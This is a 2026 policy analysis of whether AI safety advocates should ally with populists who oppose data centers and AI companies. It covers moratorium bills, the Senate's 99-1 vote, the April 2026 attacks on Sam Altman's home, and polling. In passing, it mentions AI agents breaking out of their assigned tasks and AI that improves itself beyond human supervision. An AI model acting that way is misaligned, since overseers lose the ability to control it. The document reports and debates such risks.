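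Environmentalists can reach the same fear through their criticism of economic growth. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which wants economies to stop expanding, has proposed a Limits to AI Act. Kirsten Stade introduced it on November 12 in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). She described AI agents breaking out of their assigned tasks, and wrote that human welfare seemed barely to matter to leaders who hoped for record growth. But she called loss of control a "looming risk" and soon turned to harms that were "already very real", beginning with energy, water, noise and air pollution. To show how data centers had grown, she compared the world's largest in 2010, a Chicago site that could draw 0.1 gigawatts, with a newly announced one 100 times its size.

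Stade presents the act as a limit on threats to both humanity and nature. Like Sanders's moratorium, a limit on data centers' energy use would slow frontier AI indirectly, and both would leave companies free to keep getting more out of the chips they already had. To deal with loss of control more directly, a law would also have to restrict which models companies may train or how they may use them.

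The fear became easier to voice in September. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that an Anthropic employee's resignation turned these admissions into "an avalanche". Sanders and Casar announced their ban the same week, and Mowshowitz thought it no longer seemed so crazy that such a ban might pass.

### Two meanings of "existential"

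When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez launched the moratorium bill in March, both used the word "existential", but Shakeel Hashim noted in Transformer that they meant different things. Sanders spoke at length about the possibility of AI ending humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez applied the word to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

Hashim compared this with a 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then vice president, argued that if a faulty algorithm ends an older man's health coverage, the threat is existential for him. Her argument was an effective way to demand attention for people AI was already hurting. But laws on surveillance, fake images and power bills could remove every danger on Ocasio-Cortez's list while companies kept building systems that nobody could stop.

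The difference remains in Ocasio-Cortez's later statements. She still spoke of "existential harm" in June, though her office's summary of the House bill no longer mentioned humanity's future. She has also urged Democrats to refuse donations from the AI industry. In August, Axios asked potential presidential candidates about Sanders's demand that companies stop building machines humans can't control. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, Mike Casca, replied that she was leading the moratorium bill in the House and declined to comment on halting AI itself.

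None of this proves that she dismisses the danger. She may think voters understand data centers better, or she may not have made up her mind. Hashim worries that when Sanders, who is 85, hands over his movement, she could keep the rest of his AI program but drop the part about losing control.

### The 2028 candidates

Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats it considered possible presidential candidates about Bernie Sanders' push to pause AI. According to its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, only one answered directly, and none endorsed the pause. About half didn't respond, including Harris, California governor Gavin Newsom and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg.

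| Prospect | Response in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rahm Emanuel, former Chicago mayor | "A pause is fine — but then what?" Wanted a plan for energy |
| Ro Khanna | Backed a pause on data centers in three states; didn't directly address halting AI |
| Chris Murphy, Connecticut senator | Referred Axios to an essay criticizing Silicon Valley's values |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Pointed to her data-center bill; declined to comment on halting AI |
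| Mark Kelly, Arizona senator | Opposed data centers in communities that don't want them |
| Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker, senators from Maryland and New Jersey | Cited a bill to make data centers pay their own energy costs |

Most of them had answered a question about loss of control with a position on data centers. Even Emanuel, who came closest to criticizing Sanders, thought the time from a pause should go toward meeting America's energy needs. Murphy condemned the industry more strongly, writing after a trip to Silicon Valley that "any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash". But someone can distrust the people building AI that much without thinking they will lose control of it.

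Khanna changed the most. In August he said he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that companies should develop it according to the principles in the pope's encyclical. On September 29, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that he was preparing a bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, which usually means AI that improves itself or builds its own successors. The ban is narrower than Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, but it targets the process that could most easily outrun human supervision.

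His shift came five weeks before the midterms. In August, the progressive pollster Adam Carlson had guessed that other prospects were waiting until after the election to take a clear position. But on the day Sanders released his bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

After the election, Democrats talked more about the need to act on AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that the party believed AI's rapid growth demanded action, but that is a much weaker commitment than supporting a pause. Sanders told CNN that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up", and that the question was whether they would do so fast enough. This implies that the party's leading figures had not yet joined him.

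### Shakir's charge of "coziness"

Faiz Shakir, one of Sanders's closest advisers, distrusts some of the people who share the senator's fear of losing control of AI. In the spring of 2026, according to Transformer, he accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who had "far more committed views around pausing". Shakir had been promoting local resistance to data centers, which he discussed in Flanders's *The Data Center Revolt* (2026). To someone in that position, a safety group that meets with AI companies and asks for better testing can look like part of the industry.

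The remark doesn't name any organizations, but the AI safety movement does have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Many researchers who worry about loss of control work for the companies building the systems that worry them. Anthropic's spending in the 2026 primaries, sometimes against progressives, added to the suspicion. Progressives had also seen the industry fund other advocacy. In the spring, some child-safety groups left an AI coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it.

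Maréchal makes a similar complaint about the money put into primaries, fellowships and think tanks by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long funded safety research. But Shakir takes the danger seriously and thinks safety groups should fight harder against it, while Maréchal thinks the effective altruists' money is leading Washington to believe in a danger that doesn't exist.

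The charge fits some groups much better than others. A group that depends on a company for money, jobs or access to its models has a reason to ask only for rules the company can accept. But the Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 call for a pause despite Tallinn's investment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff Sanders sought out, has long opposed the race to superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed Sanders's ban, although they have closer ties to the industry than any advocacy group.

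ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, is another awkward case for Shakir. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour say they want governments to prohibit superintelligence outright. But they oppose a ban on new US data centers because it doesn't directly address the danger and companies could still build dangerous AI. Shakir could accept that they are sincere and still be frustrated that they reject the one measure progressives had already made popular.

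## Why do safety advocates disagree about joining the populists?

Safety advocates disagree about joining the populists because the populists have many supporters but mostly want other things. Supporters of an alliance think no strong law on loss of control will pass without broad public support, and many people are already angry at AI companies. Opponents expect the populists to drop loss of control as soon as it gets in the way of lowering power bills or protecting jobs. So far, the left and right together have been good at blocking laws the AI industry wanted, but they haven't passed a federal law that would make frontier AI easier to control.

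### The case for joining

For years, safety advocates tried to persuade researchers, executives and the few officials who would listen. They avoided publicity partly because they feared that news of such a powerful technology would make people race to build it. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned about the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that the quiet approach has failed and left the public to industry lobbyists and populists.

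In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about what their movement was getting wrong, the main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that the law will reflect whichever organized groups do. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI super PACs, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy wants safety advocates to ally with people who have other kinds of power, such as workers, customers and voters.

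Safety advocates can mobilize few people of their own. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt frontier AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes this comparison. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since signing a petition is much easier than going to a march, but the data center the petitioners opposed did not go ahead.

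Supporters also think that worries about jobs can lead people to worry about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues from survey data that concrete harms move the public more than catastrophic risks do. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, talks about taking "side roads" to that subject. He would start with a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data center is going up behind the school, and a teenager spends hours with a chatbot. McCoy calls such problems symptoms. He thinks the underlying cause is a group of investors and executives who answer to nobody and can therefore take risks with everyone's lives.

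*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that a few companies cause both the everyday harms and the existential ones, so people who disagree about superintelligence can still work together to slow those companies down. It points out that much smaller coalitions have held back solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) for at least a decade. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar case and proposes that safety advocates go to unions, churches and town halls to find people who already distrust concentrated power.

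The theory works well for slowing companies down, but less well for other remedies, since public ownership wouldn't by itself make an AI controllable.

*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026) cites the Civil Rights Act as proof that a movement can force politicians to act. It oddly describes Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act, as a conservative, but he did need the movement's pressure to get it through Congress. That movement was asking for civil rights, though, while most people who are angry about AI aren't asking anyone to prevent a loss of control. This may be why possible presidential candidates prefer to talk about data centers.

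The claim that expert persuasion has achieved little is mostly right, if "little" means few laws that can stop a dangerous model. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is more positive and thinks that rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers are going "pretty well". Those rules help outsiders learn about a danger, but somebody still needs the power to act on it. The populists have done no better by that measure. They have won many local moratoriums on data centers, but Sanders's national bills haven't moved.

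### The junior partner

Leicht published *Press Play To Continue* a few days after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill. It addresses people who care about almost nothing except preventing catastrophe, and argues that even they should oppose a pause.

Leicht argues that a pause could pass only with the support of people who want it for other reasons, such as jobs, inequality or the environment. Nearly all of those causes have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies" than catastrophic risk. When the coalition has to compromise to pass a bill, it will drop whatever the fewest voters would miss. Leicht expects that to be the ban on exporting chips or the limits on what companies may develop internally. Politicians will also want a victory before the 2028 presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. So Congress would halt construction at home and promise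 to deal with the difficult parts later.

Leicht thinks AI differs from most areas of policy, where a partial victory is still worth having. He expects that a halt in only one country would move chips, money and talent to other countries, and that the next generation of AI companies would learn to stay out of reach of democratic governments. He considers the present situation lucky because frontier AI needs so much compute that governments can see who is building it, several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A badly designed pause could lose all three advantages.

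In *AI populism's safety problem*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim accepts Leicht's description of the coalition but is less sure what follows from it. Safety advocates and progressives had already been on opposite sides of primaries in North Carolina and California, and Hashim calls safety "a very junior partner" among AI's opponents. But he thinks it is optimistic, "if not naive", to expect experts to win strong rules by themselves, so populism may be the only way to get existential risk considered at all. He would join if the coalition cared about both kinds of danger, but he doubts it does yet.

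One safety advocate answered Leicht point by point in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. The advocate argues that a pause is meant to give people time to solve the technical problem, and that it hardly matters which country leads if the winner loses control of the resulting AI. The advocate also predicts that America's national security officials would never accept a US-only pause, so they would either block it or push the president to negotiate an international one. Finally, the advocate asks what Leicht would do if his transparency rules and audits showed that a system was too dangerous to build. Leicht's plan ends with unspecified "surgical policy interventions", which is a weak answer to someone who already believes that only a pause would be enough.

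In the comments, Leicht agreed that an anti-AI movement would exist whatever safety advocates did, but thought they could do very little to steer it. The prediction about national security officials assumes a lot. They would have to be strong enough to delay a popular pause for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but too weak or uninterested to stop it altogether. The president could also resist a halt, but Leicht doubts that 60 senators would support one while the president still opposed it.

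Other safety advocates reach Leicht's conclusion because they want something stronger than a construction ban. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* calls for a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centers. It argues that the moratorium would do little to slow China and could damage the movement for a treaty.

The alliance has fared better since March than Leicht expected. He wrote that an extreme demand helps a cause only if there are moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, and that Sanders had none. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had attacked the whole idea within hours. But Ro Khanna now plans a temporary ban on AI that improves itself, which looks very much like a milder version of Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders has also moved his demands closer to those of the safety advocates. Both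 changes, though, may be due more to the July incident at OpenAI than to any coalition.

Leicht's main prediction is about what happens when a bill is close to passing, and no such bill has got that far. A senator who introduces a messaging bill can include every partner's demand because nobody has to give anything up yet.

### A movement that looks manufactured

Leicht had made a different objection six months earlier in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), which warned safety funders not to create a popular movement themselves. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares about them mainly as a sign that many others feel the same way. If the politician discovers that a foundation recruited and organized them, they become much weaker evidence of how others feel, and the politician may start to doubt the people who were angry without any help.

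Leicht's premise about politicians is plausible, and AI's defenders were already looking for such connections. He reported at the time that senior officials in the Trump administration were tracking safety groups' funding and dismissing advice they could trace to the major donors. But his objection applies to building a movement, and neighbors who read zoning notices had already started the fight over data centers. Safety advocates who join it may look like opportunists, but nobody can plausibly accuse them of inventing it.

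He also argued that they wouldn't be able to steer a movement once they had one. Safety experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help because the technology keeps changing, but a crowd needs a demand it can remember. One of Leicht's examples of an already outdated demand was a limit on models trained with about 10²⁵ operations. A year later, Sanders and Casar put that number in their bill.

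A movement to reduce extinction risk also cannot easily tell whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits as the numbers changed, but no one can measure how much a law has reduced the chance of extinction. Leicht thinks the movement would therefore drift toward visible goals, such as beating big tech.

This part of his case is strong, though he probably underrates how well populist movements adapt. Some of the politicians who campaigned for Brexit later said that elites had betrayed it, and offered many of the same voters new demands. AI's opponents could do the same, which would keep the movement going but wouldn't bring its demands any closer to what a safety expert would write.

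In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht extends the worry to public attention in general. He argues that once voters care a lot about AI, they will blame it for whatever is going wrong, and AI policy will depend more on inflation and unemployment than on what AI systems do. He suggests that safety advocates were only a small part of the reason Sanders took up the issue, because opposing AI companies fits so well with Sanders's other beliefs.

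Leicht would therefore keep rules that need precision out of public view for as long as possible, and work out compromises with the industry first. For subjects bound to become popular, such as jobs, he would prepare good proposals before politicians start looking for them.

This means giving the public less say, at least for a while, over something that could kill them. Leicht admits this troubles him, but argues that elected officials may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result at the next election. Much of government works this way, but only when a mistake can wait until the next election to be corrected. The strategy also depends on the industry compromising when few people are watching. If companies can block rules quietly, safety advocates have little leverage over them except the threat of a populist alternative.

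### What happened to climate change

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* urges safety advocates to argue about compute, licensing and treaties, which they can't avoid, and to keep quiet about everything else. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth, and then spends much of her time posting about zoning. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how serious the asteroid can be.

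The warning comes from climate change. Saving the planet for one's children sounds like something everyone could support, yet in the United States it became a cause of the left. The essay gives three reasons:

- Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened industries that could afford to spend decades presenting climate action as left-wing.
- The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, were ones the left already liked.
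- Activists took positions on many unrelated causes, so conservatives who might have listened concluded that climate action came as a package with the rest.

The first two reasons apply to AI almost unchanged. AI companies have plenty of money for politics, and Sanders would probably want an international ban on a product made by billionaires anyway. The third reason is harder to test. Oil companies would have fought carbon taxes no matter how disciplined the activists were, and the essay doesn't show that the activists would have kept Republican support by staying silent on other subjects.

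It also says that polarized issues stall, which is not quite right, because one party can pass a law alone, though the law may not last. In 2022, Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote, and in July 2025 Republicans cut back much of it. A ban on superintelligence that lapsed after the next election would offer little protection, because the danger is permanent.

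Some readers of the essay drew the opposite lesson. One argued that too little contact with the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who didn't share its suspicion of profit went to work for AI companies and helped them race. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and that people who don't believe a technology works are odd allies for people who fear it will work too well. Another reader pointed out that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split about evenly on climate action, so a cause doesn't have to divide people neatly into left and right. This reader expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead, which seems quite likely given Trump's hostility to global rules on AI.

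The essay leaves room for working with Sanders on AI and favors having champions in both parties. But populists may ask for more than cooperation on AI. A reader who replied to Hashim's article thought that Sanders was persuasive because he also cared about the environment, and that safety advocates should make trades with the populist left to earn its trust. A safety group might have to endorse a 32-hour work week or a tax on billionaires, and each endorsement would make it harder to recruit Republicans.

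### The populists on the right

Safety advocates who want to avoid that choice can point out that Republicans have AI populists of their own. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split among Trump's supporters, with nationalists such as Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson opposing technology investors and their allies, such as Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz. The two groups had already fallen out over visas for foreign engineers.

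Some on the right fear the same thing as Sanders. Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) found that the right's central worry was the "singularity", the point at which AI starts improving itself and nobody can stop it. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous" things a person could do. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traces this view to the belief that God made humans in his image and gave them a place that nothing else should take. This objection is sturdier than many secular ones because a believer can hold it without a theory of how AI would escape control.

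But others on the right want something much more limited. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counselor, wants to protect children while regulating innovation lightly. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly". Donald Kendal, of the free-market Heartland Institute, wrote in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he was surprised to share nearly all of Sanders's fears, but he expected that they would soon disagree about what to do.

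Opposition to data centers attracts Republicans more easily. Leicht noted that Senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders moratorium. Representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit.

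A coalition across the parties already exists, but Leicht doubts that it can pass anything. He points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit-card interest, failed to pass, and that moderates, who hold the deciding votes, distrust whatever the two extremes agree on.

The right's populists haven't had much success with their own president either. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI in May 2026 after tech billionaires objected. Many in Washington had thought the order was settled, and that same week Bannon and his allies had asked for powerful models to require government approval. Safety advocates still need Republicans. Even in a Democratic Congress, a bill would need some Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

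### The 99 to 1 vote

The coalition's greatest success came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban. Ted Cruz's Senate version would have denied federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI.

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws drew broad opposition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* adds unions, consumer groups, civil rights groups and religious organizations.

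Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI regulation had different reasons. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide, wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity", and that country musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that stops AI from copying their voices. The conservative activist Mike Davis denounced an "AI amnesty" on Bannon's show and texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Some advocates hardly talked about AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how they warned states that they could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money as well as their share of the $500 million set aside for AI.

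Two days before the vote, this coalition nearly broke up. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists. She hoped this would help her own children's online safety bill, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. That night, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as she intended, because states still couldn't enforce a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By Monday night she had abandoned the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban altogether.

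The deal shows which partners Cruz thought he needed to win over:

| Opponents of the ban | What they wanted to keep | Did the five-year deal offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and child-safety groups | State laws protecting children | Yes, with a loophole |
| Musicians and other artists | State laws on voices and likenesses | Yes, with a loophole |
| Republican governors and legislators | The right to make their own laws | No |
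| Unions and consumer groups | State protections for workers and customers | No |
| Bannon and his allies | Limits on big tech | No |
| Safety advocates | State power to regulate frontier AI | No |

This is a small example of Leicht's junior-partner argument. Cruz made his offer to the people who had sympathetic stories and a senator who cared about them, and he offered nothing on catastrophic risk. Blackburn later gave her reasons in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, whose full title lists children, creators and conservatives as the winners. Safety advocates still got what they wanted, because the other partners had enough reasons of their own to refuse the deal.

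In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that almost nobody apart from the podcaster Joe Rogan had mentioned catastrophe in public, and that nobody on either side had offered a plan for governing advanced AI. He argued that people can defeat a bad bill while objecting to it for different reasons, but to pass a good one they have to agree on what it should say. Leicht makes the same distinction.

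The 99 to 1 count is also misleading. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote to hide the division in their party. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the ban's opponents, which is probably a better description, since only a few Republicans had to defect.

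The coalition held together after its victory. When the industry's allies tried that November to put the ban into a defense bill, UnHerd (2025) reported that the opponents again ranged from progressives to Bannon, Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. As before, they only had to agree to oppose the ban.

### The attacks of April 2026

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had approved a data center in his district, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Before dawn on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Two days later, two people allegedly shot at the same house. Nobody was hurt.

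Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, over the firebombing, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. In December he wrote on PauseAI's public chat server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group banned anyone who called for violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The two people arrested over the later shooting had no reported connection to him.

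Safety advocates immediately faced blame for the firebombing. PauseAI condemned it without reservation, but *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how both PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, still had to answer for their rhetoric. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite".

This fits Leicht's warning that critics would blame the whole field for the worst thing anyone near it did. But it is weak evidence against joining the populists. If prosecutors are right, the attacker acted out of a fear of extinction that safety advocates share, and he could have developed that fear without any alliance between them and the populists. The note at Gibson's house expressed the populists' complaint, and few people blamed safety advocates for that.

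The public reaction was more disturbing for both groups. AI insiders, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack. On Instagram, people joked about it under their own names and asked how to pay the suspect's bail. Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), connects this reaction to a belief that billionaires are forcing AI on everyone else. People who believe this don't much care whether AI is useful. Sun expects more violence unless politicians strike a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and shares the gains, though she admits she doesn't know what would be in it.

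*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attacks are a reason to organize. Climate activists spent decades telling people that their future was at stake, yet there were few attacks on oil executives, perhaps because activism gave angry people something else to do. This comparison is more hopeful than conclusive. Organizers also have to be careful about what they say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

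The attacks don't seem to have frightened politicians away from the subject. Sanders held his panel on loss of control 19 days after the firebombing.

### A deal on power bills

Suppose a governor offers AI companies faster permits for new data centers if they pay to cut every household's electricity bill by $10 a month and put $400 million a year into retraining workers. In a state with five million households, the bill cut costs $600 million a year, bringing the total to $1 billion. If the companies are building five gigawatts of data centers there, at about $50 billion a gigawatt, the deal adds 0.4 percent of the construction cost each year, so they would probably accept it immediately.

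Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits, tax incentives and state support to data center developers who met a set of conditions. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June 2026 to write those terms into law, but the Senate didn't act, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In a poll the next month, 74 percent of the state's voters opposed an AI data center in their own community. So legislators whose constituents oppose data centers may still prefer to set good terms for developers rather than halt construction.

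The table shows how the members of the populist coalition would probably respond to the imagined deal, judging by what each has asked for.

| Coalition member | What the deal does for them | Would they accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Households worried about bills | Saves them $120 a year | Yes |
| People living beside a site | Saves them $120, but brings the noise sooner | Mostly no |
| Building-trades unions | Brings more work, sooner | Yes |
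| Teachers' and call-center unions | Pays for retraining, but not for job security | Divided |
| Environmental groups | Nothing on climate or water | No |
| Critics of corporate power | Makes companies pay, but leaves them in charge | Mostly no |
| Right-wing populists | Lowers bills, but helps big tech | Divided |
| Safety advocates | Speeds up compute and adds no control over it | Mostly no |

Some of those refusals would soften if the governor improved the offer. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* asks for a halt only until public protections are in place, which leaves room for a settlement. Lawfare traces much local resistance to secrecy and a lack of negotiation. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials had discussed a Microsoft data center for over a year before residents heard about it. An open process and a quieter building might satisfy many neighbors,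 and a promise of clean power could divide the environmental groups.

The faster permits are the problem for safety advocates. AI compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, so opening every new site six months sooner would mean about 58 percent more compute at any given date (the square root of 2.5 is 1.58). One state's deal would have a much smaller effect, but other states would compete to offer the same terms.

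Safety advocates could ask for their own condition, such as a rule that no company may train a frontier model in the new buildings without government approval. Households and unions might be happy to support it, since they would lose nothing at first. But the rule could delay a company's most valuable product by months, and the company would pay a great deal to avoid that. It could offer households $20 a month instead of $10 if the governor dropped the condition. This would cost the company another $600 million a year and give households, the safety advocates' largest group of allies, a reason to leave them.

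The safety advocates might also leave the coalition. ControlAI already opposes a ban on new data centers, and it might well accept faster construction in exchange for strict limits on the models that companies train in them. Under that deal, the building trades would get their work and households would get their $10, but more data centers would be built despite the years that environmental groups had spent fighting them.

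## Do worries about jobs and power bills crowd out worries about catastrophe?

Worries about jobs and power bills don't seem to stop people from fearing a catastrophe. In the fall of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they had both kinds of worry. Far fewer name catastrophe when asked for their biggest concern, but the same is true of AI in general. Politicians may be neglecting loss of control because they are busy with data centers. The evidence for this is the weakest, but it matters most for what becomes law.

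### Beliefs, priorities and politicians' time

Someone can start worrying about their power bill without becoming less convinced that AI might kill everyone. The two worries do compete for priority, because only one can come first. They also compete for politicians' time, though less strictly. A committee can't spend the same morning on electricity prices and runaway AI, but a senator who takes up AI because of electricity prices may end up spending much more time on AI overall.

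A poll about beliefs therefore can't show what will happen in an election or in Congress. Voters may be frightened of extinction and still choose a candidate for her views on rent. Politicians may ignore the fear because they won't lose votes over it, or they may act on it because scientists have convinced them that it is justified, as happened with Sanders.

### Asking about one worry at a time

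Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey of 1,000 adults on March 2–18, 2026, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71 percent opposed building one "in your area to support artificial intelligence", including 48 percent who were strongly opposed.

In a survey of 1,330 adults at about the same time, only 49 percent were opposed to a data center, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). But Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed one, and 30 percent did. Among those who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, compared with 72 percent in Gallup's survey.

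In April, Gallup asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Half of those who opposed data centers mentioned their use of resources such as water and energy. About one in five worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Few gave a reason about AI itself. Opposition to data centers is mostly about land, water and money, so it is poor evidence that people fear AI.

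Fear of catastrophe is common too, but its size depends on the wording:

- 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30.
- 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would end humanity in a Politico poll from the middle of September, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported.
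- 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters for this poll between May 29 and June 3.

Even slightly worried people can say they are concerned about something that could "potentially" happen, but calling it likely takes much more worry. Timing may also have raised the September figures, since people answered after the July incident at OpenAI and amid public warnings from AI companies' employees. Showing how much of the difference came from those events would require a poll that asked the same question before and after them.

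The best evidence that people hold both kinds of worry comes from a single poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If 80 percent hold each view, at least 60 percent must hold both, because only 20 percent are missing from each group. That overlap would be hard to explain if fear for jobs drove out concern about control.

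The question has two weaknesses. People can call everything important for the government without having to make any trade-offs. They may also take "human control" to mean something much milder than safety advocates do, such as a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis.

Worries about catastrophe don't appear to crowd out everyday worries either. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though warnings about extinction had grown louder over those six months.

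Views on the speed of AI have been just as steady. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. In February, 63 percent had said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew's respondents could also say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

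### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans, but the parties agree more closely about control. The table adds figures from three other surveys. From May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives results from August.

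| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose a local data center | Gallup, March | 56% | 39% |
| Oppose a local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 57% | 39% |
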